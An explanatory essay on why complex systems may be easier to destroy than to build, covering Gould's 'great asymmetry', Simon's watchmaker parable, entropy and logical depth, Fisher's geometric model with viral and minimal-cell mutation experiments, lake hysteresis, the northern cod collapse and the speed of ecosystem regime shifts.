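# Why valuable complex systems are easier to destroy than to build, and what follows for the pace of technology

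## The claim and the four things it can mean

The great asymmetry is the claim that complex systems such as forests, cities, species and legal systems develop step by step over a long time, but can be destroyed in a small fraction of that time. The name comes from the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who used it in 1998 to explain why applied science so often has a part in great disasters. In debates about powerful technologies, including AI, people use the same idea to argue for going slowly, because a mistake might undo in a day what took centuries to make. The strength of this argument depends on which version of the claim is meant, and there are at least four.

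*The Great Asymmetry*, a short essay by Gould in *Science*, begins with the guillotine. In March 1792 the public executioner of Paris complained to the National Assembly that he owned only two swords and had to keep stopping to sharpen them. The Assembly asked the doctor Joseph-Ignace Guillotin for a quicker and more humane machine. Two years later that machine beheaded Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier, the greatest French scientist of his day, for his work as a tax collector. His friend the mathematician Joseph Louis Lagrange remarked that cutting off the head had taken only an instant, and that France might not produce another like it in a century.

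Gould rejected two familiar explanations for why science and destruction go together. The first is that science is good in itself but too weak to resist politics and unreason. Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, argued along these lines in 1898, as he watched governments spend the resources of science on arms. Gould replied that science has never been separate from politics, because applied knowledge has driven most social upheaval since the invention of farming. The second explanation is that science is inherently evil. Gould thought this confuses a discovery with its uses, since any discovery has many possible uses and people choose among them. Both explanations survive because the worst destruction in history did depend on applied science, though they explain that fact badly.

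Gould's own explanation was that complex and adaptive systems "can only be built sequentially" but can fall in a moment. He applied this to nearly every complex system, and his examples included the library of Alexandria, the fire of London, the last moa and the last bluebuck. In his view, science widens the gap between building and destroying but does not cause it. Gould guessed that twenty Hitlers ruled small groups of Europeans a thousand years ago, but they had only bows and battering rams, while a modern one can have millions killed in months. He suspected that average morality had improved a good deal since then. He therefore placed the responsibility on human choice and held that scientists have a special duty to give advice.

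This list is limited as evidence because it includes only striking losses, with no quick recoveries or failed attempts at destruction. The losses also differ in important ways. For example, Londoners rebuilt London, but the moa is still extinct.

### Four claims under one name

The simplest reading is *speed asymmetry*, meaning that destroying a system takes less time or money than building it. A toddler can knock down in one second a block tower that an older sister spent ten minutes building. Evidence against the claim would be systems that take as much time or money to destroy as to build. A fair comparison counts everything that went into the destruction, including failed attempts. Killing the last animal of a species takes a moment, but the hunting that led up to it may have gone on for generations. If a fortress falls in an afternoon after nine failed sieges, the time and money spent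 on those sieges count too.

*Random-change asymmetry* is the claim that most unplanned changes to a well-adapted system make it worse, even with no attacker involved. Swapping two wires at random in a working radio will probably make it work less well or stop it working. The claim would be false of a system if somebody made many random changes to it and most turned out harmless or helpful, even if the system could be quickly destroyed on purpose. The claim is limited to well-adapted systems because a badly wired radio, for example, has more room to improve by accident.

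*Irreversibility* means that nobody can restore what was lost, because the information or the conditions needed to rebuild it are gone. Burning a diary is irreversible if it was the only copy. Irreversibility does not depend on speed. A language that dies out over three generations cannot be brought back if nobody wrote it down, but a block of flats that comes down in eight seconds can be rebuilt from the architect's drawings. A successful restoration counts against a claim of irreversibility, as does, failing that, a surviving set of plans and the conditions for using them.

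*Value fragility* is the claim that slightly different values, pursued with extreme optimisation, lead to outcomes of very different worth. It can hold even if nothing breaks. Optimisation means any process, such as natural selection, design or training, that pushes a system towards a high score on some measure. For example, a courier firm that pays its drivers only for parcels per hour gets very fast deliveries but many crushed parcels. The claim would lose support if people could keep optimising harder for a roughly right measure and still like the results.

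These claims support different conclusions. Speed asymmetry alone is a weak reason for caution, since something that breaks in a day and can be repaired in a week is only a nuisance. The case for caution is far stronger when the damage is also irreversible. Random-change asymmetry is a reason to distrust careless tinkering, but it has little bearing on changes that people have designed and tested. Value fragility concerns what a powerful process aims at, and would matter even if all damage could be repaired.

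Manheim makes a related claim in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, that a technological civilisation may become more likely to collapse as its parts come to depend on one another. His basic model is a system that needs all N of its components. If component i fails independently with probability F_i, the whole system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2)…(1 − F_N), which is 63% for a hundred components that each have a 1% chance of failing. This idea is easy to confuse with the others but is better kept separate, because the formula describes how likely a system is to break, not how long it took to build or whether anyone can repair it. Manheim also grants that computer networks are an exception, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults.

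### Simon's watchmakers

Gould asserted that building goes step by step, but he did not explain why it should be so slow. Thirty-six years earlier, Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem-solving, had addressed that question in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospered, and Tempus, who lost his shop. Their watches had about 1,000 parts each, and customers kept interrupting them by telephone. Whenever Tempus put down an unfinished watch to answer, it fell to pieces and he had to start again. Hora built stable subassemblies of ten parts, joined ten of those into a larger block, and joined ten blocks into a watch, so when he answered a call he lost only the small piece he was working on.

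Suppose that each step carries a 1% chance of an interruption. Tempus finishes a watch only if he gets through 1,000 steps in a row, and the probability of that is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about one attempt in 23,000. He therefore suffers some 23,000 interruptions per finished watch. Interruptions arrive once every hundred steps on average, so the watch costs him about 2.3 million steps. The mathematician JoAnne Growney put this reasoning into a general formula. As Growney, in *Planning for Interruptions* (1982), showed, a job made of s stable pieces, each needing U uninterrupted steps, with probability p of interruption at each step, takes on average

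T = (s/p) × [1/(1 − p)^U − 1]

steps. For Tempus, s is 1 and U is 1,000, which gives 2,316,000. Hora has 111 pieces to make (a hundred small ones, ten blocks and the watch itself) of ten steps each, which gives 1,174. He would need 1,110 steps even if the telephone never rang, so the interruptions cost him only 64.

The ratio is almost 2,000 to one. Simon estimated about 4,000 because he multiplied the number of attempts by the work lost in an interrupted attempt, which he put at five steps for Hora. But nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and take the full ten steps, so Simon's method makes Hora look about twice as fast as he is. The difference doesn't affect Simon's argument. He warned that nobody should take the number seriously for biological evolution, and he thought his assumptions understated the advantage of subassemblies, probably by a large factor.

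The gap between Tempus and Hora depends heavily on how often they are interrupted. With one interruption per thousand steps instead of one per hundred, Tempus would need about 1,720 steps to finish a watch and Hora about 1,116, according to Growney's formula, and Tempus could have stayed in business. Large, unbroken jobs become hopeless only when they are long compared with the usual time between interruptions. Growney also noticed that the parable leaves out the time Hora must have spent designing stable subassemblies in the first place.

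Complex things are slow to build partly because unfinished work tends to be lost, and stable intermediate stages prevent this loss. They also make a system easier to repair, a point Gould's essay omits, provided that the damage separates the modules without breaking them. If one of Hora's finished watches falls and splits into its ten big blocks, he can reassemble it in about eleven steps, whereas Tempus would need another 2.3 million to rebuild a dropped watch. Simon's historical example was the empire of Alexander the Great, which broke up on his death into some of the large political units that had composed it.

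Damage often stops at the edge of a module, because the parts of such systems interact strongly within modules and only weakly between them. Simon called this near-decomposability and compared it to a building with well-insulated rooms, where a temperature change spreads through one room in hours but takes days to spread through the whole building. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (2002), he later attributed the same structure to all multicelled organisms. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (Stern, 2010) lists damage control as one of the two standard explanations of modularity in evolution and illustrates it with the watchmakers. The other is the ease of swapping in a better part.

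Modularity can reduce performance, though, and not every valuable system is modular. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews evidence that the best-performing solution to a problem is often not modular. In one set of simulations it describes, Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks towards a fixed goal. The circuits did not become modular, and those that started out modular soon lost their modularity. Modules appeared when the goal kept changing in ways that reused the same sub-goals. In a later simulation, they appeared when the researchers added extinctions, and without extinctions the networks became highly optimised and stayed non-modular. These are toy systems, but they suggest that a long, stable period of optimisation for one purpose can produce something closer to Tempus's watch than to Hora's.

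The parable is also about making a thing for the first time, or at least from loose parts, and copying can be much faster. Simon pointed out that reproducing a cell takes exactly as much information as producing the first cell did through evolution, yet bacteria do it every generation. The physicist Charles Bennett gave the example of a flask of sterile nutrient broth. Left sealed, it will not turn into a culture of bacteria on any ordinary timescale, but one seed bacterium will quickly fill it. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett attributes the difference to a "slow growth law": organised complexity can increase slowly, but it cannot increase quickly except by a very unlikely accident. The culture can grow quickly because the seed bacterium already contains nearly all of its complexity. So a long building time is poor evidence of a long rebuilding time. The culture will soon recover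 if one bacterium survives, but if none survives there or anywhere else, recovery will take as long as evolution did.

### The counting argument

A more general argument for the asymmetry rests on counting. Of all the ways to arrange the parts of a watch, very few keep time. Rearranging the parts of a working watch at random will therefore almost certainly break it, and will hardly ever repair a broken one. Physicists express such counts as entropy. In Boltzmann's definition, the entropy of a state is S = k log W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from the outside and k is a constant. The second law of thermodynamics holds that the total entropy of a closed system never falls, and on this view undirected change is enough to break things.

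Simon gave a numerical example, though for a different purpose. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and only one of the 10^20 combinations opens it. Spinning the dials at random will almost certainly lock an open safe and leave a locked one locked. A burglar who works blindly needs fifty billion billion trials on average, but if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about five hundred. The number of combinations is the same in both cases, so although it explains well why random change does harm, it is a poor guide to how long building takes, which depends on how much feedback the builder gets.

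The appeal to the second law has another problem, which is that living things are not closed systems. The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates heat, producing entropy fast enough to leave ample room for local order. *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics* (Bunn 2009) estimates that absorbing sunlight generates entropy at about 3 × 10^37 k per second. It deliberately overestimates the entropy reduction needed for life by comparing the present Earth with a dead one on which every atom now in living matter floats in the atmosphere as simple gas, and by assigning the living matter no entropy at all. The resulting difference is about 10^44 k, which sunlight offsets in roughly 10^7 seconds, less than a year. Life took four billion years to evolve, so the entropy requirement cannot explain why it was slow. Simon had already noted that the entropy change in forming a single-celled organism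 is trivially small and that thermodynamics fixes neither the direction nor the speed of evolution.

Entropy also doesn't distinguish the arrangements people value from the rest. Freezing a goldfish solid lowers its entropy and kills it. Bennett notes that a human body is more complex than a vat of nitroglycerine but has less free energy, the thermodynamic measure of a system's capacity for change. Coffee with cream poured on top shows the mismatch most clearly. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, simulated the mixing on a grid and estimated the complexity of each stage from the length of the shortest description of a blurred picture of the cup. Entropy rises throughout. When the particles interact, complexity starts low with two plain layers, rises as tendrils of cream form, and falls as the cup turns a uniform brown.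 An intricate state can therefore have more entropy than the dull state before it and less than the dull state after it. Blurring the picture also requires choosing which details matter. Aaronson and colleagues defend their choice on physical grounds, but entropy doesn't determine that choice.

Bennett's own measure, logical depth, comes closer to what Gould had in mind. It is roughly the number of computing steps needed to produce an object from its shortest description. A row of zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because the quickest way to produce it is to copy it out. A genome is deep because no short and fast process plausibly yields one. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he presents the slow growth law as a provable property of depth. Under this law, a fast deterministic process cannot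 turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. This is probably the nearest thing to a theorem behind the phrase "built sequentially".

Even so, depth does not measure what destruction takes away. Bennett counts dead bodies and fossils as complex, so by this standard Lavoisier's execution destroyed very little. Depth is also different from worth. Nick Szabo's *Measuring Complexity* compares the last California condor with the billionth cow. The two animals are about equally deep, but the condor would be far harder to replace, because hardly any other copies of its genetic patterns exist. Someone who wants a meal or a jacket will still prefer the cow. Szabo concludes that depth measures how hard a thing is to make, and that it is a mistake to call something valuable merely because it is hard to make.

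## Random mutations in a well-adapted organism

Random-change asymmetry is easier to test than the other claims, because biologists can alter an organism's genes at random and measure what happens.

The usual argument that random mutations mostly harm a well-adapted organism treats the quality of a system as height in a landscape. On a summit every step leads down, just below the summit most steps do, and in a valley there are many ways up. Natural selection and engineering both move systems uphill, so a system that has been optimised for a long time has few improvements left that a random change could make. Its surroundings also adapt to it. For example, a country that changed its mains voltage, even to a better one, would burn out millions of appliances built for the old one.

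The parts of an animal depend on each other in the same way. *Caenorhabditis elegans behavioral genetics*, an article about a small laboratory worm, gives the example of an animal that evolved with a steady food supply. If the supply becomes unreliable, the animal would benefit from storing fat. But a mutation that makes it eat more helps little unless the animal also makes more digestive enzymes, reproduces more slowly and draws on its reserves at the right time.

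The argument is much stronger for an organism than for a landscape, because an organism can vary in hundreds of ways at once, while a landscape has only two horizontal directions.

### Fisher's model

In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher modeled the effect of random mutations on an organism. Biologists seldom used his model until the 1990s (Tenaillon, 2014, *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*). Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each independent trait. One point is the optimum. Fitness, meaning how much an organism contributes to later generations, falls as the distance d from the optimum grows. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction and is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

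The new squared distance is d² + r² − 2dr cos θ, where θ is the angle between the mutation and the direct line to the optimum. The mutation therefore helps only if cos θ is greater than r/2d. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to any given line, so cos θ is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Dividing the threshold by this standard deviation gives Fisher's result, which Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, write in an equivalent form:

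P(beneficial) ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The formula gives these chances that a random mutation helps:

| Size of step (r) | 10 traits | 100 traits | 1,000 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the distance to the optimum | 49% | 48% | 44% |
| 10% of the distance | 44% | 31% | 6% |
| 50% of the distance | 21% | 0.6% | practically 0 |

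Larger mutations are less likely to help, and the chance of helping falls faster with size in organisms with more traits. The table also shows that a mutation is more likely to help a poorly adapted organism. For an organism with a hundred traits, a mutation that would help 31% of the time at one distance from the optimum would help 48% of the time at ten times that distance. Small random changes to a poorly adapted organism are almost as likely to help as to harm.

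A random step of length r raises the average squared distance from the optimum from d² to d² + r², wherever the organism starts, because cos θ is zero on average. Tenaillon uses a fitness function whose logarithm falls with the square of the distance, so the average mutation lowers the logarithm of fitness even far from the optimum. Close to the optimum, a mutation is very likely to be harmful, but the harm may be slight. With a thousand traits and a step one-tenth as long as the distance to the optimum, the typical mutant ends up only 0.5% farther from the optimum than its parent.

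Fisher concluded that complex adaptations must evolve in small steps. Motoo Kimura and Allen Orr later qualified this, because small beneficial mutations often disappear by chance while they are still rare. Hwang and colleagues explain that mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to adaptation.

Fisher's model also depends on the strong assumptions that every mutation affects every trait and that the optimum stays fixed. If a mutation changed only ten traits out of a thousand, by the same amount per trait as before, its chance of helping would rise from 6% back to 44%, so mutations are more likely to help a modular organism, built like Hora's watches. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, where the environment keeps changing, more complex organisms adapt by larger steps, whereas with a fixed optimum they adapt by smaller ones.

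### Measurements

Viruses are convenient for testing this because their genomes are short enough for researchers to change one letter at a time. In *The Distribution of Fitness Effects Caused by Single-Nucleotide Substitutions*, Sanjuán, Moya and Elena (2004) made 91 versions of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. Each version differed from the original by one letter, and the researchers measured its relative fitness in competition experiments. Up to 40% of the random mutations were lethal, and the other harmful ones reduced fitness by 19% on average. Beneficial mutations were more common than the researchers had expected, but the random ones raised fitness by only 1% on average. The 91 also included mutations that virologists had already described. The beneficial ones among these raised fitness by 5%, presumably because virologists mostly see mutations that have survived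 selection.

Other small viruses are about as fragile. Carrasco, de la Iglesia and Elena (2007), in *Distribution of Fitness and Virulence Effects Caused by Single-Nucleotide Substitutions*, put 66 random mutations into tobacco etch virus, one per clone. About 41% were lethal and none was beneficial. *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* examines a virus that infects bacteria and concludes that, as a rough rule for viruses of this type, at least a third of single-letter changes are lethal and the rest reduce fitness by 10–13% on average.

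Mutations also tend to be harmful in larger datasets, though their effects vary widely. *Quantifying the strength of viral fitness trade-offs between hosts* pools 457 measurements from 26 studies. Two-thirds of the effects were harmful, but most of the non-lethal ones were close to zero. Researchers can now also test thousands of mutations at once through deep mutational scanning, in which they grow a mixed library of mutants and count which ones become more common. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Velandia-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping mutational fitness effects across the coxsackievirus B3 proteome*, measured more than 40,000 changes across all the proteins of one virus. Tolerance of mutations differed markedly between proteins and between parts of the same protein, so an average for the whole organism doesn't show which regions are fragile and which are tolerant.

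Fisher's model also predicts that random changes should help a badly adapted organism more often, and the best test of this comes from moving a virus to a new host. *Effect of Host Species on the Distribution of Mutational Fitness Effects* measured the effects of the same twenty mutations of tobacco etch virus in eight plant species. In tobacco, six mutations were harmful, fourteen were neutral and none helped. In pepper, eleven were beneficial and none was harmful. In tomato, ten were beneficial and eight were lethal, so even when a badly adapted organism has more to gain from random change, some changes can still kill it.

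Two experiments on viruses suggest that well-adapted organisms have less room to improve. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus stitched together from different isolates gained 54% in fitness over about a hundred generations. A strain with a long history in laboratory cells gained 7%, too little to distinguish from chance. Silander and colleagues kept some lines of the bacterial virus φX174 at populations of only three, so that harmful mutations built up and fitness fell. About 15% of new mutations in these degraded lines were beneficial, compared with almost none in lines with larger populations.

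Viruses are an extreme case because their genomes are compact, with little spare sequence. In mammals, natural selection appears to act on only around 5–10% of the genome, so most random changes to a mammal's DNA have no noticeable effect. The asymmetry between harmful and helpful changes therefore holds for mammals only in a weaker form: among mutations that have an effect, harmful ones are far more common than helpful ones.

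### Missing genes

Deleting a whole gene is a much bigger change than altering one letter, yet cells survive many deletions. Geneticists have deleted nearly every gene of baker's yeast, one at a time, and only about a fifth were essential for growth in a rich medium. Researchers have removed up to 38.9% of the genome of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, according to *Evolution recovers the fitness of Acinetobacter baylyi strains with large deletions*. These cells had plenty of food and no competitors, so some of the genes they could spare in the laboratory probably matter elsewhere.

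Cells can also survive the loss of some genes because they have backups. *Bacterial genome reductions* describes pairs of genes in *E. coli* where the cell survives losing either gene but dies if it loses both. Because of this redundancy, testing changes one at a time can understate the danger of combining them. An engineer who removes one of two backup pumps and sees no ill effect has learned little about what will happen when a colleague removes the other.

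A team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California tried to build a cell with as few genes as possible. It started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with 901 genes, and designed a smaller genome based on what biologists already knew about those genes, but the design did not produce a living cell. The team then inserted stretches of DNA at random to find out which genes the bacterium could do without. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that 240 genes were essential, 432 were dispensable, and losing any of the remaining 229 slowed growth to some degree. *Trimming the genomic fat* explains that the next design worked because the team kept genes that mattered for healthy growth and avoided deleting both genes in a pair that could back each other up. After a further round of deletions, the cell took about 180 minutes to divide, compared with 60 for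 the original.

A random change to a cell is often harmless, even though a change carefully planned by experts can kill it. Many of the random insertions were harmful, but the team learned things from them that it had not known when it made its first design.

### What selection adds

Most mutations are useless or harmful, but evolution still makes progress because selection removes harmful mutations and spreads helpful ones. In Fisher's model, suppose an organism with a hundred traits receives a hundred random mutations, each a tenth the size of the organism's original distance from the optimum. If it keeps them all, it ends up about 41% farther from the optimum. If selection discards every harmful mutation and keeps every helpful one, it ends up about 18% closer. Real selection is less efficient, since chance eliminates many helpful mutations, but whether the organism moves toward the optimum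 or away from it still depends on selection.

The best-known demonstration comes from the biologist Richard Lenski, who in 1988 began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor, moving a sample of each into fresh medium every day. Fitness rose by about 30% in the first 2,000 generations. Nobody chose or designed the mutations, and Tenaillon notes that some of those that took over these populations raised fitness by as much as 10% each.

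Selection can also make up for a large loss. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) competed a version of the minimal *Mycoplasma* with 493 genes against its 901-gene parent strain. The loss of 408 genes had cut its fitness by 53%. Four populations of the minimal cell then evolved for 2,000 generations, which took 300 days. Their average fitness rose to 0.998 of the original strain's, a difference too small to detect. The minimal cell adapted 39% faster than the larger one, although nearly all its remaining genes were critical. *Evolution recovers the fitness of Acinetobacter baylyi strains with large deletions* describes a similar recovery in another bacterium.

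This is strong evidence against the idea that a damaged complex system must take as long to recover as it took to build, but weaker evidence against the idea that the damage is irreversible. The cells regained their ability to compete through new mutations in the genes they still had, and the missing genes did not come back. The cells presumably still lack any ability that those genes provided but that life in a flask of nutrient medium does not require. The recovery also relied on populations of more than ten million cells each, large enough for every letter of the genome to mutate more than 250 times during the experiment.

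*Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* describes average fitness as a balance between selection, which raises it, and mutation, which lowers it. If mutations arrive too fast, selection can't keep up and the population dies out. Some researchers hope to treat viral infections by raising the virus's mutation rate, which may be partly how the hepatitis C drug ribavirin works. In dengue virus, selection usually keeps up. According to *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps*, 40–50% of genomes carried harmful mutations, which roughly halved average fitness, but rare beneficial mutations still lifted the average above the original virus's after four or five transfers to fresh cells.

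A small share of the original virus can be enough to rescue a population full of errors. *Mutagenesis Scanning Uncovers Evolutionary Constraints on Tobacco Etch Potyvirus Membrane-Associated 6K2 Protein* describes a library of mutants covering every single-letter change in one of the virus's proteins. The library could not infect plants by itself, but it could when researchers mixed in as little as 5% unmutated virus.

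### Mutation, selection and human decisions

People seldom choose changes at random, and even a little knowledge of the right direction helps a lot. Suppose a designer at distance d from the optimum takes a step of length r, and the angle between the step and the direct line to the optimum has cosine c. The squared distance to the optimum then falls by 2cdr − r², so any step shorter than 2cd helps, and the best step has length cd. If c is 0.1, the step is about 84 degrees off the direct line, which is almost sideways. Yet it still helps if it is shorter than a fifth of the distance to the optimum, however many traits there are. With a thousand traits, random steps a tenth of that distance long help only 6% of the time.

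The same formula also favors small steps. The planned benefit grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the damage grows with its square, so our poorly informed designer would do harm with a step of half the distance. That is a reason to break up a reform when nobody understands its effects well, but only if the landscape is as smooth as Fisher assumed, which it often isn't. For example, a country that moves its traffic from the left side of the road to the right has to switch all vehicles at once.

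Human decisions can also resemble selection. Restaurants try different menus, and those whose menus nobody likes close. This works when there are many copies, failures show up quickly, and one failure doesn't bring down the rest. A country has only one currency and usually one electricity grid, so it has to live with a bad change until somebody can reverse it. Speed matters because harmful changes can build up faster than they are removed, as they do in a virus under a mutagenic drug. A hospital that changes its drug protocol, rota and record system in the same week will struggle to work out which change caused a rise in errors.

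I think mutations are therefore a poor guide to most deliberate changes taken as a whole, but a reasonable guide to their side effects.

The first minimal genome's designers knew what they wanted to remove, but unforeseen effects of the removals killed the cell.

The weight the side effects deserve depends on how close a system already is to its optimum, which people usually don't know. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) gives this uncertainty as a reason why Fisher's geometry has had limited practical use. Two people can accept the geometry and still disagree about a school reform because one thinks the schools are near their optimum and the other thinks they are far from it.

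People may also disagree about which standard to judge a system by. A mutation that makes a virus fitter is bad for the patient, and lethal mutagenesis works as a treatment because it ruins a well-adapted virus. Similarly, if lobbyists have spent decades improving a tax code for their clients, most random changes would make it worse for those clients, but that is no reason to expect them to make it worse for everyone else.

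## Lakes, fisheries and forests: how fast they collapse and how far they recover

The minimal bacteria that regained their fitness in 300 days lived in flasks where conditions stayed the same. A damaged ecosystem often lacks that advantage, because its plants and animals help to create the conditions they need. The trees of a cloud forest, for example, collect water from passing clouds. If loggers cut them down, the ground can become too dry for new trees, even if the climate has not changed. The result can be hysteresis, in which a system that has tipped into another state does not return when conditions go back to what they were at the tipping point.

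### A lake with two stable states

Shallow lakes that receive fertiliser and sewage are among the best-studied examples. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, explain how such a lake can stay clear for years while nutrients build up, then suddenly turn murky. Water plants keep the lake clear by taking up nutrients, holding down the sediment, and sheltering algae-eating water fleas from fish. Once the water becomes too murky for the plants, they die. Fish then eat the water fleas and stir up the mud while feeding, so the water stays murky.

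Scheffer and colleagues reduce this to one equation for x, the amount of nutrient held in floating algae, which is what clouds the water:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·x^p / (x^p + h^p)

Here a is the nutrient input from outside and b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients. The last term is recycling inside the lake, which is minimal while x is well below the threshold h and climbs towards its maximum, r, once x passes h. The exponent p determines how sharply recycling rises around h.

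Setting b, r and h to 1 and p to 8 gives a lake with strong hysteresis. The lake settles where gains and losses balance, at a = x − x^8/(x^8 + 1). Depending on the input a, this equation has either one solution or three. When there are three, they are a clear state, a murky state, and a tipping level between them from which the lake moves toward one state or the other.

| Nutrient input (a) | x in the clear state | Tipping level of x | x in the murky state |
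|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | – | – |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 0.70 | – | – | 1.68 |

Suppose farms and towns slowly raise the input from 0.35. The lake stays fairly clear until the input reaches 0.66, and then x jumps from 0.77 to 1.64. If the towns then build a treatment plant and cut the input to 0.60, or even 0.50, the lake stays murky. It clears only when the input falls to 0.39, about 40% below the level at which it turned murky, and x then drops from 1.20 to 0.39.

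Between those two inputs, a brief shock can move the lake from one state to the other. At an input of 0.50, if people remove enough fish to push x below 1.00 for a while, a murky lake will then clear by itself and stay clear. Whole-lake experiments with this "shock therapy" have worked where nutrient levels were not too high. A storm can turn a clear lake murky by pushing x above 1.00. The lake's safety margin, which Scheffer and colleagues call its resilience, is the distance between the clear state and the tipping level. This margin shrinks from 0.50 to 0.28 as the input rises from 0.50 to 0.60, although the water looks only slightly worse.

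Ecosystems can lose resilience for years before a shock makes them collapse, so people tend to blame the last shock. A hurricane in 1947 wiped out the water plants of Lake Apopka in Florida and probably triggered the collapse of its water quality, but changes in the surrounding farmland had already made the lake vulnerable. In the Caribbean, fishing had removed most of the fish that could eat algae from the coral reefs. The coral still survived a hurricane in 1981 because sea urchins ate the algae that invaded the damaged reefs, but algae overgrew it after a disease killed most of the urchins. Estimates of how long these ecosystems took to destroy should include the years in which they lost their resilience.

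Hysteresis is also different from slow recovery. In the equation, the lake clears about as fast as it clouds if the nutrient input passes each threshold by a similar margin. The damage is reversible, but reversing it takes a larger cut in nutrients than preventing it would have. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its underwater plants in the late 1960s and early 1970s, as phosphorus increased. They returned in the 1990s, when phosphorus was well below the level at which they had disappeared.

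Some lakes, perhaps including deep ones, may have no second stable state. If p is 2 instead of 8, recycling never rises by more than 0.65 times the increase in x, while losses rise by the full increase. The lake then clouds gradually and clears along the same path. Scheffer and colleagues warn that a sudden change in an ecosystem does not prove that it has two stable states, because a steep but smooth response can look much the same.

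### The collapse of the northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, declined through the 1970s and recovered briefly in the 1980s. The stock then collapsed within a few years. Canada imposed a moratorium in 1992, although small inshore fisheries continued in most years. The spawning stock (the total weight of mature fish) reached its lowest recorded level in 1995.

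Overfishing was only part of the cause. The water was extremely cold, and the capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. The death rate of adult cod from causes other than fishing rose from below 0.4 a year to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. Without any fishing, about 67% of adult cod would survive a year at a rate of 0.4, but only about 8% at 2.5.

The stock remained low through the 1990s, grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, and then stopped growing until 2024. Canada reopened the commercial fishery that year and allowed total removals of 21,317 tonnes in the first season. At the start of 2026 the spawning stock was an estimated 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. That is 2.3 times the limit below which the government considers a stock critical, and high enough for the cod to count as "healthy".

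The conservation group Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) warns that that word overstates the progress. The stock assessment partly supports this objection. The critical limit is 40% of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. Scientists have lowered their estimate of that stock as the growth and survival of the fish have changed, which also lowers the limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that the cod's status has therefore tended to improve more with each assessment than the amount of fish would justify. The reopening in 2024 also followed a revision of the limit.

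But a lower limit cannot explain the whole recovery. The same assessment puts the spawning stock at 284,000 tonnes in 2022, so it nearly doubled in four years. This estimate is uncertain because fishers have returned fewer tags from marked fish than the scientists expected, and the scientists have left out the tagging data since 2020 while they look for the reason. Cod are smaller for their age than in 2015, and capelin are still below pre-collapse levels. The reported catch in 2025 was 28,245 tonnes, or 3.5% of the 1968 peak.

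The government has since raised the catch limit for 2026 from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, according to ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium*. With recreational and other catches included, total removals would probably be close to the 64,301 tonnes in one of the assessment's scenarios. In that scenario, the stock has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% if all fishing stopped.

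Whether the cod stock fell faster than it is recovering depends on when the decline is taken to begin. The final collapse took about five years, and the recovery has already taken more than thirty. But the stock began to decline in the early 1960s, and the fall from then until 1995 took about as long as the recovery has so far.

It is also unclear whether the cod show hysteresis. Fishing has killed less than 5% of adult cod a year since 2004, and for much of that time the stock barely grew. A second stable state could explain this, but so could a shortage of food, as the lack of capelin accounts for most of the estimated natural deaths since 2010. The cod are good evidence that the effects of a collapse can outlast heavy fishing by decades, but weak evidence that the ecosystem has two stable states.

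### Do larger ecosystems collapse more slowly?

*Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems* (Cooper, Willcock and Dearing, 2020) compares the area affected with the time taken in 42 cases where an ecosystem changed from one lasting state to another. Larger ecosystems took longer to change, but the time grew much more slowly than the area. It increased roughly as the area to the power 0.221, so an ecosystem ten times as large took about 1.7 times as long, and one a thousand times as large about 4.6 times.

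This relationship predicts that an ecosystem the size of the Amazon rainforest would take 49 years to collapse once something has triggered the collapse, with a confidence interval of 10 to 260 years. One the size of the Caribbean coral reefs would take 15 years, with an interval of 5 to 50.

The 49-year estimate for the Amazon deserves particular caution because only four of the 42 cases were on land. Those four followed a steeper line than the cases in water, which suggests that a large forest might take longer than that to collapse. Cooper and colleagues also included only changes that had happened and had not reversed by themselves during the original study. Their data can therefore help estimate how long a collapse lasts, but not how likely one is or how often ecosystems recover from the same pressure.

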